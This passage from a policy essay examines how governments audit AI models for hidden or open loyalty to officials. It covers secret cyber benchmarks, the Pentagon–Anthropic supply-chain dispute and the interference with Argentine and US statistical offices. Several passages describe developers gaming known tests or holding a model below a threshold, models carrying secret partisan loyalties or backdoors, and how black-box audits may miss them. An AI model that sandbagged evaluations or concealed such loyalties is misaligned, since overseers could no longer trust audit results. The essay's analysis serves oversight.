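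An intelligence officer used the procedure in 2019 to complain about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, withheld it after the Justice Department advised him that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, without disclosing its contents, and Congress received it about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump removed Atkinson the following April. Congress has since made the inspector general the sole judge of what counts as urgent, so a director can no longer withhold a complaint on the ground that Maguire used. But the president can still remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night, including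 the Pentagon's.

The 2019 complaint also reached a House that the opposition controlled. A committee led by the president's allies might have read it and done nothing.

The law forbids agencies to punish an analyst who uses this route, including by taking away her clearance. However, she would have to seek a remedy from inspectors general and her own agency, because courts rarely review clearance decisions. Officials can also suffer for their ordinary work. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, in 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, fired officials who wrote an assessment on Venezuela that undercut one of Trump's legal arguments. The group says she later fired the officials who released the assessment to it under the Freedom of Information Act. When the first officials were dismissed, Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation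 of intelligence.

### Why a government might keep its tests secret

Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also makes the test harder for developers to game. A developer that has the questions can train a model on them and raise its score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere, and a developer that knows the threshold can hold a model just below it.

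The Semafor opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government has little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It says early access mainly gives the government a head start on capabilities it could use for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column acknowledges the objection that Americans would not accept secret tests for drugs or cars.

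The argument about training applies to loyalty at least as well as to hacking, since a supplier that knew the 400 pairs of tips could teach its model to treat just those pairs fairly. This justifies hiding only the pairs and perhaps the precise threshold. The auditors could still publish the kind of comparison they ran, which office-holders it covered, and whether the model passed. Keeping those secret would mostly protect the office-holders.

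### Paying someone else to check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a centre run by the MITRE Corporation, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

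The proposal is modelled on a federal programme for approving cloud-computing services, in which outside assessors, normally paid by the cloud company, examine a service before an agency authorises it. The research centres would be more independent, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from AI developers. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff, which CAISI would struggle to afford on $10 million a year.

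But the Pentagon funds all four centres. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would therefore be checking its own sponsor's judgement. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, run by Emil Michael, is the main sponsor of the other three. Sponsoring agreements last at most five years, and the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre before renewing one. An earlier paper by the same organisation, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, praises these long partnerships for ensuring "alignment with government priorities", but also maintains that the centres' independent status lets them be objective.

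Both claims can be true when a centre assesses a company's model, since the sponsor wants an accurate answer. If the model serves the sponsor's own superiors, the centre would have the same reason for caution as the director of the audit body. That reason would be weaker, because the president cannot directly dismiss a Lincoln Laboratory engineer, and a centre with many other projects could survive losing one. Its staff could also use the whistleblower procedure, which covers contractors. If two centres assessed the same model separately, an official who wanted to suppress a finding would have two reports to suppress.

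The proposal was written only to improve the measurement of cyber capability, and it would do that. To make it useful for testing loyalty, Congress would have to pay for the assessment outside the Pentagon's budget and receive the report at the same time as the agency.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force could in theory recommend such changes. Its chair, Jay Clayton, succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence, so he also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members and Michael as one of three vice chairs.

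The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead a risk study that the Force commissioned from the president's science advisers. The Force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, Clayton said in an interview covered by CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

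One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which could include whom a government's AI obeys, but Clayton's public comments have been about companies. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he wants a better system for reporting incidents and is considering making reports mandatory. His example was a set of Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. With mandatory reporting, the executive would learn more about companies' mistakes, but outsiders would learn nothing new about the executive's own systems. The president would also be among the first to read any discussion in the study of AI loyal to a president.

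Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. No statute backs the Force, so Trump can extend, redirect or close it when the 120 days end.

Its main public result by early December was a timetable. On 3 December the White House said the companies behind the September accord had committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They were also to announce by the end of 2026 how they would monitor their models to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model that quietly favoured a minister's allies while doing its assigned job could satisfy that requirement.

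## Federal neutrality rules and the Anthropic dispute

Although the NSA's threshold for cyber capability is secret, the government's rules on political bias in AI are public. President Trump set them in July 2025 in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In December his budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). These rules have more to do with whose interests a model serves than the cyber tests do, and the executive wrote them without a vote in Congress.

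### Truth and neutrality

Trump's order requires agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and not slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

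The order names only one dogma, DEI, and all its examples of bias are ones that American conservatives complain about, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. When Vought restated the principle, he left out the words "such as DEI", so his version reads as a ban on slant in any political direction, including the president's.

A vendor must give the agency its acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question), the content filters, any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. But agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which auditors looking for a secret loyalty would want.

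The agency that buys a model decides whether it complies with the rules. If the vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor for removing the model. Outsiders cannot enforce the rules in court, because the order creates no rights against the government. Vought's guidance exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

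Vought did not require independent testing of models for neutrality. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that an April 2025 budget-office memo did require independent evaluation of the AI systems that agencies acquire. Vought's guidance builds on that memo, so an agency might still have to arrange some independent evaluation, but not specifically of a model's politics. He did tell agencies to give their staff a way to report biased answers. This would help with crude bias, but an employee who sees a model rank one tip low has nothing to compare it with.

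Hickok also doubts that the administration applies the rules evenly. Her organisation and others warned the budget office that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. She wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use. The rules make this possible because xAI signed its main federal contract before the guidance came out, and agencies have to amend older contracts only "to the extent practicable".

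### How an openly loyal model could pass

Suppose auditors write 100 test cases for the security ministry's model, which has a standing instruction to rank the minister above the ministry's lawyers. In each case the minister asks for a surveillance request that the lawyers have called unlawful, and the model drafts it in 96 of them. The model would score 96 per cent on a standard that measures whether it follows the directions of accountable officials, and 4 per cent on one that measures whether it refuses unlawful requests. Even if the auditors ran the test honestly and reported every result, the incumbent group would have decided the outcome when it wrote the standard.

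The 96 drafts might not count as a fault under current American rules. An agency that used such a model for intelligence work could treat it as an exempt national security system. If it were not exempt, the agency could argue that obedience to a minister is not an ideological dogma, that the ministry rather than the developer wrote the instruction, and that the staff who use the model can read the instruction. Under Trump's order, disclosing the system prompt is one way for vendors to comply with the neutrality principle.

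The model could breach some clauses of the guidance. If the minister's directions favoured his party, the model would hardly be a nonpartisan tool. If it told an analyst that a request was lawful and hid the lawyers' objection, it would violate the truth-seeking principle, though it might just draft the request and make no claim about the law. The guidance would apply even if the ministry had added the instruction itself, because it covers any language model that an agency buys, however the agency later modifies it. But the penalties fall on the vendor, and the ministry would have to rule that it was itself in breach.

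The model's secret preference for the president's allies would fare worse under the neutrality principle. If the developer built it in deliberately, it would be a partisan judgement that users cannot see, which the principle forbids. Vought also suggests that agencies ask vendors for the results of tests that use pairs of politically oriented prompts, much like the auditors' 400 pairs of tips, though the vendor would run those tests.

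The rules are therefore stricter on hidden loyalty than on open loyalty. This makes sense for ordinary political bias, because readers can allow for a slant they know about, but much less sense for an instruction to override the law. An analyst who reads such an instruction may be unable to do anything about it, and the person under surveillance will never see it.

### The Pentagon and Claude

The administration's dispute with Anthropic, which some officials blamed for Burns's removal from CAISI, began over contract terms. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses", according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions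 but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply, as a company essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

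Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". This is a concern that the supplier might build a secret loyalty into the model. But in court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not dispute that Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

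Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and that the official record did not explain why this testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Lamerton and Roger's results on black-box audits suggest one reason it might fail. But those results would be a reason to distrust every supplier's model, and the government was left arguing that it could not trust Anthropic in particular because of the company's hostility in the press.

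Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin gave it an early victory on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026), but in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. The two courts' final rulings also differed, largely because the laws define the risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

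| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must intend harm | Yes | No |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to follow required procedures | Unlawful | Harmless |
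| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The D.C. Circuit relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had apparently considered the same incident and given it little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

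The appeals court also found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The point about training is sound, because whoever trains a model can give it a hidden loyalty. The point about updates is weaker, because Lin found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like conventional software and has to train a new model, which the Pentagon would then test.

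Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The surviving designation remains in force. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

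### Officials or suppliers

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that unelected technology executives should not determine the fate of the armed forces. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that can overrule a defence secretary could use that power for its own ends. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed at a meeting that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans, which would be a bad way to run a war. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful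 military uses.

The argument is a better reason to buy a different product than to impose the designation. Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The Pentagon also seems able to accept some limits. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact wording may matter a great deal, since a ban restricts the Pentagon less if the Pentagon decides what counts as mass surveillance.

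The argument for letting suppliers refuse is strongest when the checks inside government are weak. A president can dismiss the auditors, inspectors general and agency lawyers who might object to a system, but not a company's chief executive. Like the South Korean commanders, a supplier can withhold cooperation that a leader needs, and it can do so publicly before the system is in use. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the court's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses, and some will probably decide not to.

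Even a determined supplier is a limited check. Anthropic's bans were only contractual, with no technical enforcement, and it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude might also seldom refuse a government that ignored the contract. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports a test by the evaluation firm Vals AI in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one military target in 73 per cent of its responses to plain requests about simulated drone images. Marking a target in an image is very different from firing a weapon, but Anthropic, whose October rules bar the use of Claude to build targeting software, called the findings "not acceptable". The Pentagon also had other suppliers and needed only months to arrange a replacement.

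Nobody in the litigation alleged that the Pentagon wanted a model loyal to a particular person. Its demand for "all lawful uses" would exclude helping anyone seize power illegally. But Pentagon lawyers would usually decide what was lawful until a court disagreed.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also make it harder to sell the government a model that refuses illegal orders. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, under the ruling the law covers a supplier's actions that could limit functions the government believes it needs. The court was not considering a model built to obey the law, but a department that believed its orders were lawful could use the same reasoning to call a model's refusal a supply-chain risk.

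### Law-following AI as the standard

O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed "law-following AI", which would refuse to break the law even if its owner or user ordered it to. An audit body could adopt this standard. It would need a list of the laws that matter most, such as constitutional rights and criminal statutes, and would have to test the system as the ministry uses it, with any standing instructions in place.

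The auditors could keep their 100 unlawful surveillance requests, and add 100 lawful but controversial orders and 100 whose legality is doubtful. A good model would refuse nearly all the unlawful orders, carry out nearly all the lawful ones, and refer the doubtful ones to a human lawyer and keep a record. The ministry's model would fail because it drafted 96 unlawful requests. The lawful orders would guard against a model or an auditor that obstructs an elected government's policies.

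This standard would probably miss the secret preference for the president's allies, because there may be no law about the order in which a ministry reads its tips. The auditors would still need to compare paired tips, and they would need a neutrality rule that covered office-holders as well as ideologies.

The harder problem is who interprets the law. In February 2025 Trump issued an executive order that makes his and the attorney general's legal opinions binding on executive-branch employees in their official work. If auditors had to follow those opinions, they would have to treat the minister's surveillance requests as lawful once the attorney general approved them. Executive lawyers sometimes approve things they should not. In 2002 the Justice Department secretly endorsed a definition of torture so narrow that it permitted brutal interrogations, and it withdrew the opinion two years later.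 If the supplier's lawyers interpreted the law instead, the company would regain the veto that Hegseth objected to.

Courts are the best candidates to decide which orders are legal, but they are slow and rarely rule on an order before someone carries it out. A model could follow their existing rulings over any contrary opinion from the executive, and refuse only orders that are clearly illegal. American military law similarly requires soldiers to obey lawful orders but does not excuse a crime committed under an obviously unlawful one. Human lawyers inside the executive would still decide the doubtful cases, which gives those in power considerable leeway. Even a model that followed the law perfectly might not resist a leader who changed the law first, as in Davidson's account of Venezuela.

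Congress could write the list of laws into a statute, along with the rule that court decisions outrank the president's opinions. If the standard were only budget-office guidance, a later director could change it as easily as Vought dropped three words from the neutrality principle.

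## Statistical offices whose findings displeased the government

An executive that writes the audit standard can determine a result before anyone runs a test, and it can remove the people responsible for a result it dislikes. Governments have removed people from statistical offices, which resemble audit bodies because their specialists work inside the executive and publish findings that may embarrass the ministers above them. After such removals, official inflation figures in Argentina were wrong for years, while job figures in the United States appear so far to be free of manipulation.

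### Argentina replaces its price statisticians

Argentine inflation passed 12 per cent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. Graciela Bevacqua ran the team that calculated the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, INDEC. Guillermo Moreno, the domestic trade secretary, was responsible for keeping annual inflation below 10 per cent. According to Knowledge at Wharton, President Néstor Kirchner ordered Moreno and the economy minister to replace Bevacqua because she refused to say which businesses supplied the prices. She left on 29 January 2007, when some economists were expecting a bad figure for the month. According to GlobalCapital's *Argentina*, Bevacqua says the government dismissed her for disobeying orders to manipulate data. Both reasons could be true, since an official who knew which shops were in the sample could pressure those shops.

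Beatriz Paglieri, a government appointee, took her place. Within weeks critics alleged that the government had changed how the January index measured health costs and tourism, La Nación reported. INDEC's staff began to protest. In April the government changed the institute's top management. Goldman Sachs welcomed this as a step towards restoring the institute's credibility but thought it too early to say whether the interference had stopped, according to LatinFinance (2007). In July courts raided the institute's offices for documents, prosecutors asked to question Moreno and Paglieri, and Kirchner accused some employees of conspiracy, according to MercoPress' *Kirchner claims there's a plot to hike inflation indexes* (2007). Most of the technical staff eventually left, and Moreno's associates took nearly all their places, according to El Cronista.

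INDEC put inflation for 2007 at 8.5 per cent. A group of its displaced experts put it at 22 per cent, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). These experts knew INDEC's methods, but they also had a grievance, and the government dismissed private estimates, saying they relied on small and unrepresentative samples.

### Checking the index from a supermarket website

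*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) provided a better test. Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used software to record the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain each day from October 2007 to March 2011. He averaged the price changes within categories such as milk, then combined the categories using INDEC's own weights, which represent each category's share of household spending. He compared the result with the official figures for food, drink and household goods.

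He did much the same with supermarkets in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and found that one shop's website could stand in for a national survey. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent in the official figures, and in Venezuela it was 27.43 and 29.38 per cent. In Argentina it was 20.14 per cent online and 8.38 per cent officially. Over the whole period Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35 per cent.

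Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap between his figures and INDEC's, but it remained each time. The supermarket might have been unusual, so he tried a second one, a small online shop with richer customers. INDEC might have sampled goods under price controls, so he built an index from the 597 products that had been under such controls at some point. He also recreated the basket of basic foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, and found that its cost had risen by 91 per cent rather than the official 31.

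The official figures rose and fell with the online ones but at a much lower level, and an index built from a third of online inflation closely matched the official index. Cavallo guessed that somebody reduced the final total, which only a handful of people saw, instead of altering individual prices. If he was right, hundreds of employees could have kept recording prices honestly without making the published figure accurate.

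The government had more difficulty keeping related statistics consistent with the consumer price index. INDEC's figure for economic growth depends on a separate measure of inflation. If that measure had been as low as the consumer index, reported growth would have exceeded 10 per cent for several years, which nobody would have believed, so the government let the less-watched measure rise faster. A false audit report on a ministry's model would be easier to sustain because it has few such connections to other published numbers.

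### Fines and parliamentary immunity

The government could not easily stop software abroad from collecting prices from shops' websites, but it could punish people in Buenos Aires. In February 2011 it sent letters to several economists, imposing fines of typically 500,000 pesos (roughly $120,000 at the time) and threatening jail if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates. The government cited a truth-in-advertising law and accused consultancies of selling false information, GlobalCapital reports. Most of the independent economists complied, according to Cavallo. Seven provinces, which depended heavily on tax money from the national government, announced that they would stop publishing their own price figures.

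From 2011, opposition members of the Chamber of Deputies got around the fines by collecting inflation estimates from private economists, averaging them, and announcing the result each month without naming the economists. Argentina's constitution, like the American one, protects legislators from prosecution for opinions they express in office. For 2012 the legislators' figure was 25.6 per cent and INDEC's was 10.8 per cent. Readers could not examine the methods behind the anonymous average, and the arrangement depended on economists who already had estimates.

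None of this made INDEC correct its figures. Outsiders had detected the manipulation within a year, yet it continued for about eight more. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its data, but the manipulation ended only after a new president took office in December 2015.

The new government brought Bevacqua back and asked INDEC to produce a new price index within two months. She said an index produced that quickly would not be credible, and lost her job for the second time, according to Amstat News. In the meantime, INDEC referred the public to indexes from the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis, which had kept publishing theirs.

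### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Labor Department, reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers reply, but these revisions were unusually large. Within hours Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, a career economist whom President Biden had appointed. Unlike Collin Burns, who lost his post at CAISI before he could produce a finding, McEntarfer lost hers after her bureau had published one.

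Trump wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad, and that McEntarfer had faked earlier figures to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. One of his examples was a revision that cut the bureau's job estimates by 818,000, but the bureau announced it in August 2024, less than three months before the vote, when it could only hurt Harris. The commissioner also has no role in producing the estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025). *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026), by Bloom, former commissioner Erica Groshen and colleagues, notes that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation.

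McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, but the term did not protect her because the statute sets it at four years "unless sooner removed".

William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, took over as acting head. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He withdrew the nomination when some Republican senators opposed it. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked at the bureau since 2015. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Without the need for Senate confirmation, Antoni would probably have got the job.

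### The figures after the dismissal

The bureau has continued to publish bad news. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, Reuters reported. On the day the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the bureau published the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. On 4 December 2026 it reported that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, and it cut its estimates for the two previous months by 78,000 jobs. Trump called the country's jobs numbers "the best ever" the same day, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Best Ever'*.

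Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In February the bureau also confirmed that it had overestimated employment in March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, but the correction suited Trump because most of the twelve months it covered fell under Biden. Somebody could also have softened the unwelcome figures before the bureau published them.

A comparison with tax records is more informative. Nearly every American employer must file unemployment-insurance tax records with a state agency, and once a year the bureau checks its monthly survey against them. If someone had been padding the monthly figures since August 2025, the survey should have drifted well above the tax records. *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that the survey was too high by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 per cent, for March 2026. The average gap over the past ten years,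 in either direction, was 0.2 per cent. The bureau makes this comparison itself and the result is preliminary, but the underlying records come from the states. The comparison covers only the number of jobs, and there is no equally complete record of prices.

The bureau's work has also suffered from shortages of staff and money. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be vacant at the start of 2026, and that in 2025 it reduced the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer-price indexes for lack of resources. A 43-day government shutdown left October 2025 without an unemployment rate, the first such gap in the bureau's history. Congress and presidents of both parties had underfunded the bureau for years, so not all of this can be attributed to the quarrel over one report. Whatever the cause, a smaller sample makes errors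 more likely and makes honest errors harder to tell from manipulation.

Losing public trust can also harm the economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the dismissal raised economic uncertainty enough to cost about $20 billion in output, compared with a bureau budget of $704 million. The estimate is rough because it relies on counts of newspaper articles about uncertainty in the weeks before and after the dismissal, and Trump had announced new tariffs the night before, which may also have raised uncertainty.

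Statisticians can also face accusations when they report better news. On 26 November 2026 Trump called the government's pre-election growth figures "FAKE" and demanded an investigation, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake'*. He did so because the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISSI, had just revised third-quarter growth up from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent.

### Why a new head cannot change the numbers at once

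*Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* (Smith) notes that the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics is the only political appointee in an agency of about 2,000 people. Groshen and other experts thought that even an ill-intentioned commissioner could not meddle with the data in the short run without anyone noticing, according to a New York Times article quoted by FlowingData (2025). Companies send most of the payroll data through an electronic system with strict limits on access, and the bureau turns it into a report on a tight schedule. The bureau's methods are public, and Matsumoto promised the Senate that career staff would approve any change to them and that the bureau would announce the change in advance, along with the research behind it.

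INDEC also had many employees and published methods, so these protections can fail. The difference seems to be how far down the ranks the removals went. Kirchner's officials removed the head of the price team and then most of the specialists, whereas Trump removed one person and left a career deputy in charge. That could change, because the administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees to make them easier to fire, and Groshen fears this will reach the statistical agencies.

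A new head can also make a difference without changing any figures. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, McEntarfer's successor also has an incentive to avoid being fired, and the bureau could change the format of its reports to please the president.

The twelve-person audit body in the earlier example is more exposed to interference than the bureau, because its director can edit every report herself. It also has no fixed publication schedule. Investors would notice within minutes if the monthly jobs report failed to appear, but nobody outside the government knows when to expect an audit of the security ministry's model.

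### Prices and models

The safeguard that worked best in Argentina was outside replication, in which people unconnected to the statistical office repeat its measurement. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), applied INDEC's pre-2007 methods to prices that anyone could look up. An outsider would find it much harder to repeat an audit of a classified model.

| What an outsider needs | Argentine prices | American jobs | The security ministry's model |
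|---|---|---|---|
| Something to measure | Prices in any shop | State tax records | The model and its instructions, which the ministry controls |
| A known method | INDEC's earlier methods and weights | The bureau's published methods | The audit body's test, if it publishes one |
| A reason to check | Wages and bond payments depended on inflation | Investors and employers use the figures | Mostly political or journalistic interest |
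| Freedom to publish | Fines and threats of jail from 2011 | No comparable penalties | Possible prosecution if the result is classified |

Replication would work better for government AI that the public can use. Suppose a tax office runs a chatbot for taxpayers, and the audit body tests it with 400 pairs of questions, one in each pair from a critic of the president and the other from a supporter. It reports that the critic got the less helpful answer in 205 pairs, about what chance would produce. If the body published its method, a university could write 400 new pairs and run them through the same chatbot. If the critic got the less helpful answer in 290 of those, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the audit body would have to explain it. The public cannot use the security ministry's model. Outsiders could test the supplier's commercial version, but it lacks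 the minister's standing instruction.

Finding nothing wrong would also be weaker evidence of honesty when outsiders test a model than when they check a price index. Cavallo's method confirmed the official figures in Chile, so it could clear an honest office as well as expose a dishonest one. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that if outsiders could only chat with a model and found nothing wrong, that would be little evidence that the ministry was honest.

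The closest equivalent to the state tax records would be a second set of evidence that the ministry doesn't control, such as a copy of the model, its instructions and a log of its rankings. An office that answers to the legislature would hold it, and would need its own funding, given what happened to the Argentine provinces. The people affected would be little help as witnesses, because someone who reports the president's ally to the security ministry never learns where the model ranked the tip. Argentine shoppers, by contrast, could see that prices had risen by more than 8.5 per cent.

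### Findings that nobody wrote

Both cases are known because a government publicly removed someone over a number that others could see. Some removals get much less coverage than others. The American Statistical Association counted 86 news outlets that covered McEntarfer's dismissal within four days, but found only about eight articles on Lawrence Greenfeld, who lost his post as director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics in 2005. He had refused to alter a summary of a survey on traffic stops, which found that police searched black and Hispanic drivers more often than white ones. If he had agreed to the change, there might have been no articles.

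Government Executive (2025) reported that some federal employees feared McEntarfer's dismissal would lead to meddling in their own work. An employee with that fear may drop a question before collecting any data, which leaves no false figure for someone like Cavallo to catch and no dismissal for a newspaper to report. Famous dismissals can also make suppression look more common than it is, because statistical offices publish thousands of unwelcome numbers without anyone losing a job, and that isn't news. So the two dismissals cannot show how often governments suppress technical findings, and they probably make detection look easier than it is.

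## Statutory independence after Trump v. Slaughter

The law let Trump end Erika McEntarfer's term at the Bureau of Labor Statistics whenever he liked, so the term gave her little security. Congress had protected the members of several dozen federal commissions from being removed this way. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for one commission, and its reasoning probably covers most of the others.

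### What Humphrey's Executor had allowed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five members who serve seven-year terms. A 1914 law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one of them, William Humphrey, a conservative, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

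In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. The justices reasoned that the FTC was different because it mostly helped other branches, by investigating and reporting for Congress and by advising courts, and so exercised "no part of the executive power".

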